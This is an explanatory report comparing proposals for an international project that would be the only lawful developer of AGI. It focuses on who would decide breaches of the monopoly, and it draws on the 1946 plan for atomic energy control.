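# Deciding who has broken the rules when one international project is the only lawful developer of AGI

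## What is a development monopoly for AGI, and what would a breach finding be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most or all of the work that people do. Several researchers have proposed that governments develop it through a joint project, an institution that they sponsor and oversee together. Some of these proposals would also give the project a development monopoly, a rule that only the project may develop AI above a stated limit. Anyone else who exceeds the limit without the project's permission is engaged in unauthorised development, whether or not their country ever joined. Such a rule needs somebody with the authority to declare whether a particular actor has broken it. That declaration is called a compliance finding, and it is a breach finding if it goes against the accused.

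No development monopoly for AGI exists as of December 2026, and governments are still discussing much milder arrangements. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body. In late November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Since nobody has made a breach finding under an AGI monopoly, the evidence on how one might work consists of proposals, existing law and precedents from other technologies.

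### AGI, frontier models and compute

Researchers do not agree on what AGI means, which is a problem for a rule that reserves AGI to one developer. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis acknowledge in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that where AGI begins is contested. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a much more demanding definition than most in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note for Forethought. He defines AGI as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the relevant people, at any level of expertise. His draft treaty would have an expert committee decide, if necessary, when somebody has crossed that threshold. AGI would already exist by then, so a rule meant to prevent unauthorised AGI has to apply earlier, while a developer is still building it.

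This is why the proposals refer to frontier development. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as systems at or near the current state of the art in key capabilities. The definition is relative, so the frontier moves whenever someone releases a better model. A judge needs a more fixed standard, and most designs use the amount of computing a developer uses.

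Developers train a model by having computers process enormous amounts of text or other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. The total amount of arithmetic in a training run is its training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is a limit on training compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. MacAskill's draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher.

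Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. A thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, while a hundred thousand would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁷. The larger run needs a very large data centre, but the smaller one would fit in a small part of an ordinary one, so a lower threshold gives inspectors more places to check.

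Hausenloy and colleagues prefer compute to data or algorithms as a measure because chips are physical and easy to detect, and cloud companies already track their customers' usage. They expect the measure to weaken as algorithms become more efficient, because a developer can then get the same capability from fewer operations, and a run below the threshold may produce a model that the threshold was meant to stop. They therefore propose lowering the threshold over time. That seems unavoidable, but it means that whether a run is legal depends partly on when it takes place, and each reduction brings more data centres under scrutiny.

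### Three kinds of joint project

A joint project need not be a monopoly. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of what they call AI bridge powers: countries with considerable talent, data and computing equipment, but without the scale to keep up alone. They put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, which a group of countries could share. A country that cannot pay must either rely on American or Chinese systems, which their owners can restrict or withdraw, or use less AI and fall behind.

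Events have since given this argument some support. In June 2026 European organisations gained access to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, and the order lasted until 1 July. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) use the episode to restate the case for a partnership, which both had helped to make. They concede that Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI compute of the United States, and that the newer methods for spreading one training run over distant data centres have not been demonstrated at the scale of the largest models.

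A project of this competing kind may soon exist. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It has over €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Members of such a partnership can break their promises to one another about money or secrecy. But Abecassis and colleagues propose no ban on anyone else, so an American company that trained a larger model than the partnership's would break none of its rules, and there would be no unauthorised development to find.

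MacAskill's design adds a ban, at first for members only. He calls the design "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project, though the draft treaty would let a member train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and the member accepted oversight to check that the model was not acquiring a meaningful ability to automate AI research.

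Countries that stay out of Intelsat for AGI take on no such obligation, but they have a strong reason to act as if they had. A non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably kept below the threshold and has not attacked members by cyber or other means. It then receives a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that loses good standing loses these benefits and all AI-related trade. An adverse decision about a non-member is therefore formally a decision about its status, though in practice it may differ little from a penalty.

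Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would impose a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else. They would require cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a set threshold, and would use export controls to keep AI chips from states that refused to sign or did not comply. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before. *Taking control* (2023) also presents MAGIC as the world's sole AGI project, under a global cap on compute. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside the moratorium's political feasibility and the legal rules for enforcing it, even though the whole design depends on nobody else building advanced AI.

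Other countries could also get a stake in AGI without a joint project. Under the open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI within rules set by their host government, and investors around the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares that carry voting rights and a claim on profits. The host would promise not to seize the companies. If there were several companies, competition would stay lawful. A single company would come closer to a monopoly, since friendly governments might subsidise it and restrict its rivals' access to chips, but no treaty would outlaw other developers.

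A stricter alternative is to have no lawful developer for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out terms for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until someone can develop it safely. Under that agreement, an inspector who found a superintelligence project would not need to check whether anyone had authorised it.

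### Why proponents want exclusivity

The main argument for a monopoly is that it would remove the pressure to race. Safety work takes time and computing power, and a developer that uses them for safety can lose customers and influence to one that does not. Hausenloy and colleagues expect unsafe systems to win under those conditions. A developer without competitors could work more slowly. MAGIC would stop building whenever it failed to show that a system was safe, and would wait for new evidence before starting again. MacAskill similarly thinks that even the ability to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement.

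All of this assumes that other developers have really stopped. If a hidden project continues while the joint project pauses, the pause gives time to the developer least willing to obey. The benefit of a monopoly therefore depends on someone being able to find hidden projects and prove their existence firmly enough for governments to act. An open rival is also a problem. MacAskill concedes that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a UN-led project to include China, and that this could lead to racing or conflict.

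Proponents also expect a monopoly to improve security. Anyone who copies a model's weights has, for most purposes, the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. This supports government involvement more than it supports a monopoly, since a government could in principle help guard three companies, not just one. A monopoly does leave fewer places and fewer people to guard. An international project loses some of this advantage because, as MacAskill notes, it involves more actors than a purely American one, which could make its secrets harder to keep.

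The main drawback of a development monopoly is that it concentrates power. Whoever controls the only lawful developer of AGI may gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, which MacAskill lists among his chief hesitations. They would have even more power if they also decided who had broken the rules.

### From evidence to a finding

In discussions of arms control and AI treaties, "verification" often means everything between a first suspicion and a punishment. That covers four different things, which an invented case helps to separate. Suppose a data centre in a country outside the joint project starts to draw enough electricity for a hundred thousand AI chips. Its owner says it runs chatbots for paying customers.

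Verification means gathering and checking the evidence. If the country lets them in, inspectors compare power readings with chip sales and examine the machines' records. They may find something inconclusive, such as four months of missing records. Somebody then has to decide whether a training run above the threshold took place, who was responsible for it, and whether they had permission, though the evidence may well not settle these questions. This decision, the compliance finding, requires a rule, a standard of proof, and a person or body with the authority to apply them.

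How to respond is a separate decision. Member governments could agree that the country trained a forbidden model and still impose no penalty, perhaps because they need its chips or gas. They could also want to punish it on a suspicion that no inspector has confirmed. In an appeal, the country asks someone other than the original judge to review the case, and may produce the missing records.

When one body takes several of these steps in a single vote, its members' views on the penalty can easily affect how they judge the facts. A government that fears a trade war has a motive to find the evidence weak. MacAskill's draft treaty at least lists the good standing of a non-member and the enforcement of the agreement as separate decisions, though the same voters would make both.

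How hard it is to establish a breach depends on the regime, and licensing is a useful comparison. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system in which governments could require risk assessments and approval in advance, as well as reports on how data centres are used. An international agency would monitor the national regimes, and a state without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. A company that wanted to train a large model under these rules would apply, name its site and submit its risk assessment. In a dispute, the judge would know who the developer was, have a file to read, and need to decide whether the company had met the standard.

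Under a development monopoly, the same company has no reason to apply for anything. It builds in secret, or it builds in the open and denies that the work is frontier training. The judge has no application file to examine and must first decide whether a forbidden project exists at all. Breaches can also come from within the one lawful project. It might train a model that its members never approved, or a member state might use its data centres for its own purposes. Violations by the project, its staff, its contractors or its member states are insider breaches. In these cases the judge knows where to look, but the accused hold much of the evidence, and there is no other lawful developer whose conduct could serve as a comparison.

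A licensing authority deals mostly with developers who have applied to it, and a monopoly leaves very few of those. The two systems still overlap, because a licensing authority also has to catch developers who never applied, and the permissions in MacAskill's draft treaty add a little licensing to a monopoly.

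## What do the published designs say about who decides?

Every design for a development monopoly raises four questions: who watches for unauthorised development, who rules on compliance, what follows from the ruling, and who can contest it. Most published designs are closer to sketches than to draft law, but the hypothetical data centre with four months of missing records is still a fair test of them.

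### MAGIC has no judge

Under MAGIC, oversight starts with the cloud-computing companies that would have to block large training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this requires no new domestic monitoring. The signatories would then verify one another's enforcement, which Hausenloy and colleagues compare to proposals for an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities. But they mention a monitoring agency only once, to ensure that developers follow the best safety techniques.

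Relying on cloud providers works well when the developer rents its computers from another company. In the test case the owner and the developer may be the same company, which would have to report itself. A government training a model in a military data centre has no outside provider to report it. MAGIC's second check, a directory of AI chips, would help here, because any developer using a hundred thousand chips must first obtain them. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. That would leave few actors to check, but the estimate dates from 2023, and they expected the number to grow as chips became cheaper.

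If the signatories caught one of their members breaking the rules, their export controls would cover chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. These controls apply to "non-compliant signatory countries", but no person or body is assigned to declare a country non-compliant. Countries that never signed face the same controls without any finding, so a finding matters only for signatories, which would then be treated like non-signatories.

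Perhaps each exporting government would decide for itself, as governments usually do with export controls. The United States might then cut off a country that Japan still considered compliant, and the effect on that country would depend on whose equipment it needed. The members could instead vote, but the design contains no voting rule for this. If the consortium decided, the only lawful developer would be judging its own potential rivals.

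The gap would matter less at the beginning. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to grow out of national moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries. National regulators and courts could then decide whether a company had broken national law, and the company could presumably appeal as usual. The gap becomes a problem when the suspect is a government, because its own courts may be unwilling or unable to rule against it.

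Andrea Miotti, who helped to write the MAGIC proposal, also drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) with Akash Wasil. It takes some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Parties to the draft treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute limit, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's review of such proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The draft leaves the organisation that would enforce the cap to later negotiation, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention set up its own organisation, with its own inspectors.

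### CIGI's separate adjudicator

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, published a design that comes much closer to specifying who decides. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty with separate protocols, one of which covers threats to public safety. That protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Only a joint laboratory could develop third-tier systems, whose risk is tolerable, and nobody could develop fourth-tier systems until better safeguards existed.

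Five bodies would run the protocol: an agency, a scientific commission, an adjudicator, a political council and the laboratory. In the test case, the agency would probably notice the data centre first, because it monitors states and firms. It also writes the licensing standards and accredits the national organisations that apply them. The agency can license and audit developers directly in countries that have no accredited organisation.

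The commission assesses how risky different types of model are, using tests of their capabilities and proxies such as training compute. Its assessment helps to determine the tier, and therefore whether a run needs only a licence (the second tier) or breaks the monopoly (the third). When scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to rely on the most cautious reasonable estimate, partly to give developers a reason to improve the science. Uncertainty about a model's danger would therefore count against its developer. This precaution doesn't help when it is unclear whether the run took place at all, which is the main problem in the test case.

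That question would go to the adjudicator, which hears disputes between member states and cases from countries without an adequate legal framework. It issues findings and recommends remedies or penalties to the council, which decides on enforcement. An advantage of this division is that even if the council declined to punish a country, the finding would stay on record and other governments could act on it.

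The protocol also has a second route to punishment, which could conflict with the first. The agency recommends enforcement measures to member states in response to "a given instance of non-compliance". Someone must first establish that non-compliance, and apparently only the agency could do so. If it recommended sanctions and the adjudicator later found no breach, governments would have to choose between two official findings. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not say whether the council could reject the adjudicator's view of the facts, or whether a state could appeal against it. They also do not say who may bring a case. If only another member state can, a breach might go unjudged because no government wanted to be the accuser.

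The accused would normally be a state, even when a company did the training. Under one of the protocol's possible obligations, no state may allow a system that poses an unacceptable risk to public safety to be built or used within its sphere of effective control, unless the international community has authorised it. A government that knew about a secret project and did nothing has plainly allowed it. It is less clear whether a government that failed to notice the project has allowed it, and an adjudicator would have to settle this early.

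Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary and acknowledge that the monitoring and enforcement procedures need more work, so some of these gaps may just be unfinished drafting. But the decision to have the joint laboratory make recommendations to the council, alongside the commission and the agency, looks deliberate. The laboratory, as the only lawful developer in the third tier, would have a regular channel to the body that punishes its competitors.

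An adjudicator also needs to see the evidence, but inspectors cannot share all of it freely. Under *Article IX* of a draft treaty that would restrict AI research, an international agency would place its own auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research. The agency would report the information to an executive council, keeping as much sensitive material as possible confidential. This would protect trade and state secrets, but the council would be relying on the agency's summary of records it might never see.

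### IAIGO punishes first and hears appeals later

Christoph (2024) gives the most detailed rules on appeals in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, a report for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. IAIGO would be a treaty organisation under the United Nations that would enforce a moratorium on unauthorised AGI development and coordinate an international research programme, bringing in the leading existing projects.

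A global registry would record the sale and use of powerful computing equipment. Cloud providers would supply encrypted usage data, and software would flag anomalies for people to investigate. Inspectors would visit high-risk facilities every quarter and others once a year, and 30% of inspections would be unannounced. IAIGO would replace its independent auditors every two years to keep them from becoming too friendly with the organisations they audit.

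Christoph divides violations into three tiers. Tier 1, which carries the heaviest penalties, covers unauthorised AGI development and deliberate evasion of monitoring. Tier 2 covers failure to report significant compute use, and Tier 3 covers late reporting. In the test case, the penalty would depend largely on why the four months of records were missing. If the owner was careless, it might face a technical audit, a fine and a temporary suspension of its research. If it destroyed the records to hide a training run, it would lose access to computing power, and its staff might face criminal prosecution.

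The immediate penalties apply to "verified Tier 1 violations", but Christoph does not say who would verify them. The Executive Council seems most likely to do it, since it enforces IAIGO's rules. The council would include representatives of the leading AI nations, rotating members from other regions, and private-sector leaders, so a company executive could vote on whether a competitor had broken the law.

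It is also unclear how many votes a finding would take. Christoph's description of the Council provides for qualified majorities and no vetoes, but a later chapter on crises refers to "the usual consensus requirement". If the Council needed consensus, one ally of the accused could block any finding. In an emergency, the chair and two deputy chairs could act together before the full Council met, and their powers would include shutting down AI systems and restricting computing power worldwide. The Council would review their action within 48 hours.

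A sanctioned developer could appeal to an independent panel, which would hear the case within thirty days and make a decision binding on everyone. The penalty would already be in force by then. This order makes sense because a developer allowed to keep working until the case ended might finish training the forbidden model. But if the data centre really was running chatbots, the owner could lose most of its customers in thirty days, and an acquittal would not bring them back. A developer that did commit a Tier 1 violation could have the restrictions lifted after showing full compliance for 24 months.

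IAIGO would also have a separate system for disputes. The parties would first try mediation, unless the matter was urgent, and then go to arbitration, which would have to finish within 60 days. A tribunal of nine judges would hear appeals from the arbitrators and would need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, to decide. If five judges thought a country innocent and four thought it guilty, neither side would have enough votes, and Christoph provides no rule for what would happen next. If the sanctions stayed in place, the country would still be punished even though most of the judges thought it innocent. The tribunal is supposed to be the final authority on disputes, but the appeals panel's decisions are also binding, so it is unclear which would prevail if they conflicted.

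Christoph relies on the UN Security Council to act against a state that refuses to comply. The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto either measure. Even if IAIGO's own Council had no vetoes, the United States and China, the leading AI powers, could each block IAIGO's strongest form of enforcement. IAIGO would probably have to enforce a finding against either of them through its own penalties, such as trade restrictions on AI hardware, which other member states would have to apply.

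IAIGO's General Assembly, which elects the Executive Council, has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. Countries with advanced AI get more votes than others, and Christoph limits any coalition to 40% of the votes so that none can dominate. But critical decisions need a two-thirds majority, so a coalition with 34% of the votes could block them while staying under the limit.

### Judging a state through its regulator

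Some designs mostly avoid an international trial by letting national authorities decide who has broken the rules. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from 2024, starts with a ban on superintelligence for about twenty years. National regulators would enforce the ban, and the plan would later add international institutions, including a joint research project called GUARD. In the first phase, a single national regulator would investigate, decide and punish. It could stop a training run, withdraw a developer's licence, or dissolve the company and auction its assets.

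The regulator is supposed to be adequately independent of politics. That would be hard to achieve in a one-party state, where the regulator answers to the same leadership that may be backing the laboratory. Even if an honest regulator inspected the data centre in the test case and accepted the story about chatbots, a rival government would have little reason to believe its finding.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes that national authorities regulate the companies and an international agency check the regulators. Auditors of the largest data centres might test the usage reports by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered too late might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, which would protect the owner's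 secrets. The puzzles would not settle the test case, because chips running chatbots are busy too. Belfield says the regulator should halt any run that broke the rules, and the laboratory and the data centre might face sanctions, depending on how far each was to blame.

The international agency would instead decide whether a state's system of regulation deserved the certificate the state needs to import chips. It could refuse a certificate by showing that the rules were weak or that the regulator never inspected anyone, which is much easier than proving that a particular training run had taken place. The risk is that a country with excellent regulation of its companies could pass while its army trained a model in secret.

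The threat of losing chips is strong because so few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. A cut-off could therefore work even if only a handful of governments took part, but those governments would decide in practice whether it happened, whatever the agency had found. The threat also loses force against any country that learns to make its own advanced chips.

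Belfield proposes that a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the frontier training runs. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, later absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. It would become a monopoly gradually, operating alongside licensed competitors for some years.

The Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation is closer to MAGIC. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Tolga Bilge proposed a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that would study how to make AI safe and develop models above one compute threshold, while nobody could train models above a second, higher threshold. Miotti and Wasil list the treaty among the proposals on which they based their own compute cap.

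Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty without a joint laboratory. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of the models and of the developers' security and management. The network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. It would assess how dangerous a project was, but a monopoly also needs somebody to decide whether the project was allowed at all.

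### Thirty per cent of members and an off-switch

A 2026 proposal would spread the power to act much more widely. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few secure sites and monitor everything that AI systems there exchanged with the outside world. Development above a set threshold would be lawful only under its supervision. The test case would be simpler under these rules, because a hundred thousand advanced chips outside the approved sites would be suspicious whatever they were doing.

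The organisation would respond to violations by withdrawing access in stages. A state would lose the most advanced models for a minor violation. It could then lose all advanced models and, in the gravest cases, some of its general computing power. Heavier penalties would need the support of more members. Governments would judge both the facts and the penalty in a single vote, because no separate body would establish the facts first.

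Member states would also hold remote off-switches for data centres, which a large minority could use together. The proposal suggests about 30% as an illustration, though the figure could be higher. The threshold is low so that a group of states cannot shield a dangerous project. In an organisation with thirty members, nine could switch off a data centre even if the other 21 believed that its owner was innocent. As a last resort, a single state with the necessary weapons could decide by itself that a data centre's owner had broken the rules and attack the data centre. The organisation would place its sites far from cities for this reason.

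The off-switches have one advantage over an ordinary court, because member states could also use them on the organisation's own sites to stop it if somebody captured it or its leaders abused their position. An adjudicator that depended on the organisation for its budget and evidence might find it much harder to stop the organisation.

### The designs side by side

The table compares the four designs that both reserve the most advanced AI development for a shared institution or programme and describe how their members would enforce the rule.

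| Design | Who watches | Who makes the finding | What follows | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Cloud providers; signatories verify one another | *Empty* | Export controls on chips, designs and equipment | *Empty* |
| CIGI protocol (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | The agency | The adjudicator, though the agency can also recommend enforcement | The council decides on enforcement | States can bring disputes to the adjudicator; no appeal against its findings |
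| IAIGO (Christoph) | Registry, inspectors and independent auditors | *Empty* | Loss of compute, trade restrictions, fines, possible prosecution | Sanctioned developers, before an appeals panel; parties to a dispute, before a tribunal |
| Compute-control organisation (2026) | The organisation and its member states | *Empty* | Staged loss of access, off-switches, in extreme cases an attack | *Empty* |

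Five cells in the table are empty, and three of them are in the column for the finding. Whoever controls the penalty would probably make the finding by default. Under MAGIC that would be the governments that export chips, under IAIGO the Executive Council, and in the compute-control organisation whichever group of states had enough votes to act.

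## How did the 1946 plan for an atomic monopoly propose to judge violations?

In 1946, the United States proposed a comparable monopoly for atomic energy. The Americans who first designed it spent little time on who would judge violations, because they expected a monopoly to make violations obvious. Governments then argued for months over who could block a punishment, but they never settled who would decide that a country deserved one.

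The United States had dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities in August 1945, and no other country had the weapon. On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission. Its tasks included proposing how to eliminate atomic weapons and how to protect countries that complied from countries that cheated. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power utility, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, presented the consultants' conclusions on 16 March, after about seven weeks of work.

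### Why inspection alone would fail

Many people at the time wanted a treaty that banned the bomb, with inspectors to enforce it, and the consultants started with the same idea. But atomic power and atomic bombs require mostly the same materials and plants, so a country could build nearly everything it needed for a bomb without breaking the treaty. Inspectors would have to work out what it intended to do next.

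The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates the type of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check the accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students. They would see industrial secrets, which the consultants thought Americans would resent as much as anyone. Good scientists would not want the dreary job. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its staff could not look for kinds of factories they didn't know about.

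These objections show that inspection would have been expensive and unpopular, but they don't prove that 300 people would have missed a diversion. The consultants relied more on a political argument. Every inspection would imply that the host government might be lying, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme. As long as nations competed in atomic energy, Barnard and colleagues thought, no amount of ingenuity would let inspectors cope with the resulting fear. They still considered inspection vital, but looked for a system that would leave inspectors much less to do.

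### Making the operation itself illegal

The 1946 plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, operate every plant that could produce material for bombs, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. Nobody else could lawfully do any of this, for any reason.

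The 1946 plan would have made it illegal for anyone but the Authority to mine uranium or run a reactor that made plutonium, whatever the purpose. As the Acheson-Lilienthal report puts it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." Any other mine would be a violation from the day it opened, whereas if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, somebody would have to follow the ore from each mine to its final use. A reactor that made plutonium would be illegal even if its owner sincerely meant to heat a city with it. The text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a reactor "a plain and simple danger signal" that should lead an international agency to take preventive action.

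Uranium made this argument much stronger. The consultants believed that it was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction and that rich deposits were fairly rare, so the Authority's geologists could survey the likely places and gradually rule most of them out. Whether AI has an equivalent to uranium is a separate question. The Acheson-Lilienthal report also required the signals to come early enough for other nations to respond, "alone or in concert".

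The consultants conceded that a determined cheat could hide a single operation by camouflaging it or choosing a remote site. But a secret programme would need a mine, a refinery, a plant to produce the bomb material and a place to assemble the weapons, and they thought an effort on this scale would be impossible to hide. This was a natural conclusion after their recent tour of Oak Ridge, the enormous uranium plant in Tennessee, but it depended on the technology staying that big. They admitted that no law of nature required separation plants to be so large or to use so much power. This is partly why they wanted the Authority to do research as well as policing, so that its staff would be the first to learn of any easier method.

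The consultants were also quick to infer hostility from illegality, describing a national violation as an unambiguous signal "of warlike purposes". But an illegal mine proves only that somebody broke the rules. It might belong to a smuggler in a province that the government barely controls, and threatening that government with war would be a serious mistake. Under the monopoly, unauthorised mining is an offence whatever its purpose, but other governments still need to know the purpose before they can choose a sensible response.

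### Where the line ran

The consultants wanted the Authority to have a monopoly only over "dangerous" activities, meaning those that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. An activity counted as dangerous even if a country would need several other plants before it had a bomb, so the Authority alone would carry out mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives. An all-embracing monopoly would have been simpler to police, but the consultants rejected it because it would disrupt industry and its restrictions might irritate countries until they stopped supporting the plan.

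Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. Much of this freedom depended on denaturing, adding a substance to plutonium or uranium-235 that would make it unsuitable for explosives but still usable as fuel. A country could remove the substance, but only with a complex installation and considerable skill.

The consultants called large power reactors running on denatured fuel, which might produce between 100,000 and 1,000,000 kilowatts, "more marginal" but still safe if somebody supervised their design, construction and operation. A country that diverted the fuel from one might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

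The danger-signal argument does not help much with these reactors. A national power reactor would be legal, so its existence would not be evidence of a violation. The violation would be misusing it, for example by slipping uranium into the structure to make new plutonium. An inspector would have to decide whether somebody was running a lawful plant unlawfully, which the consultants considered far harder than spotting an operation that should not exist. They hoped to make this easier by approving designs in advance and having builders use fixed iron or lead parts that nobody could replace with uranium. The Authority would also own the fuel and lease it out. The exception to the monopoly was large, since the Acheson-Lilienthal report estimated that about half of the world's atomic power might eventually come from national or private reactors.

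The line would also move as the science changed. The consultants expected great difficulty in drawing it "near the middle of the spectrum of activities", and nearly as much in redrawing it later. They listed three options for who could approve a change, but did not choose one: individual nations, a UN body such as the Security Council, or the Authority alone.

In a memorandum of 5 July 1946, annexed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the American delegation proposed giving this power to the Authority. The Authority could then turn a lawful reactor into a violation even if its owner had changed nothing. The delegation added that the Authority's powers should not be absolute or free from review. The treaty would have to specify which of its decisions were final and which were not. Representatives of the UN and of member countries could inspect the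 Authority's own plants and records.

### Plants on other countries' soil

The Authority would have no territory, so each of its plants would be in a country that could seize it. At the beginning all the important plants were in the United States. According to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, other countries could then rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

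The consultants proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations to maintain a strategic balance. They did not expect the Authority to defend them, because a UN guard could be little more than a token against the host country's army. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would not need to fall behind, because they would have similar plants on their own. The consultants estimated that the country would then need a year or more to make enough atomic weapons to influence a war. Keeping stockpiles small and denatured would help preserve that delay.

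The 1946 plan treated interference with an international plant as an offence in itself and as the clearest possible sign of danger. A government might shut out the Authority's engineers long before it had produced any plutonium. If other governments had to wait for proof that it was making a bomb, they would lose most of their warning time.

Governments would presumably have agreed easily that soldiers had occupied a plutonium plant. Slower interference would have been harder to judge. If a host country had cut a plant's electricity by half during a bad winter, it might have been preparing to seize the plant, or it might have been short of coal.

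To identify violations, the consultants relied on signals so clear that governments would see them and act. They named no court to judge such cases. In effect, each government would judge for itself, and the system's design was supposed to lead them all to the same judgment. To hold the Authority itself to account, the consultants suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee it roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

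### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American proposal. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that Baruch wanted a say in the policy and disliked the publication of the consultants' report. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to continue their work under Baruch, partly to stay free to object in public.

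In a speech to the UN Commission on 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, Baruch kept the main argument. Visible operation of a dangerous plant by anyone except the Authority would be "an unambiguous danger signal". Baruch then added punishment, which should be as immediate and certain as possible, for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
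- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority, or contrary to one

Baruch left the size of the penalties to the negotiators but suggested that individuals could face trial on the principles used against Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says the punishment in Baruch's plan was automatic and went much further than the consultants had recommended.

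A penalty can be automatic only after somebody has established the offence. Most of Baruch's five offences fit the consultants' approach, since a judge could establish them by finding out what existed and who controlled it. But the fourth, "wilful" interference, requires a judgment about intentions, which the consultants had hoped to avoid. In the case of the power cut, a judge would have to decide whether the country was really short of coal.

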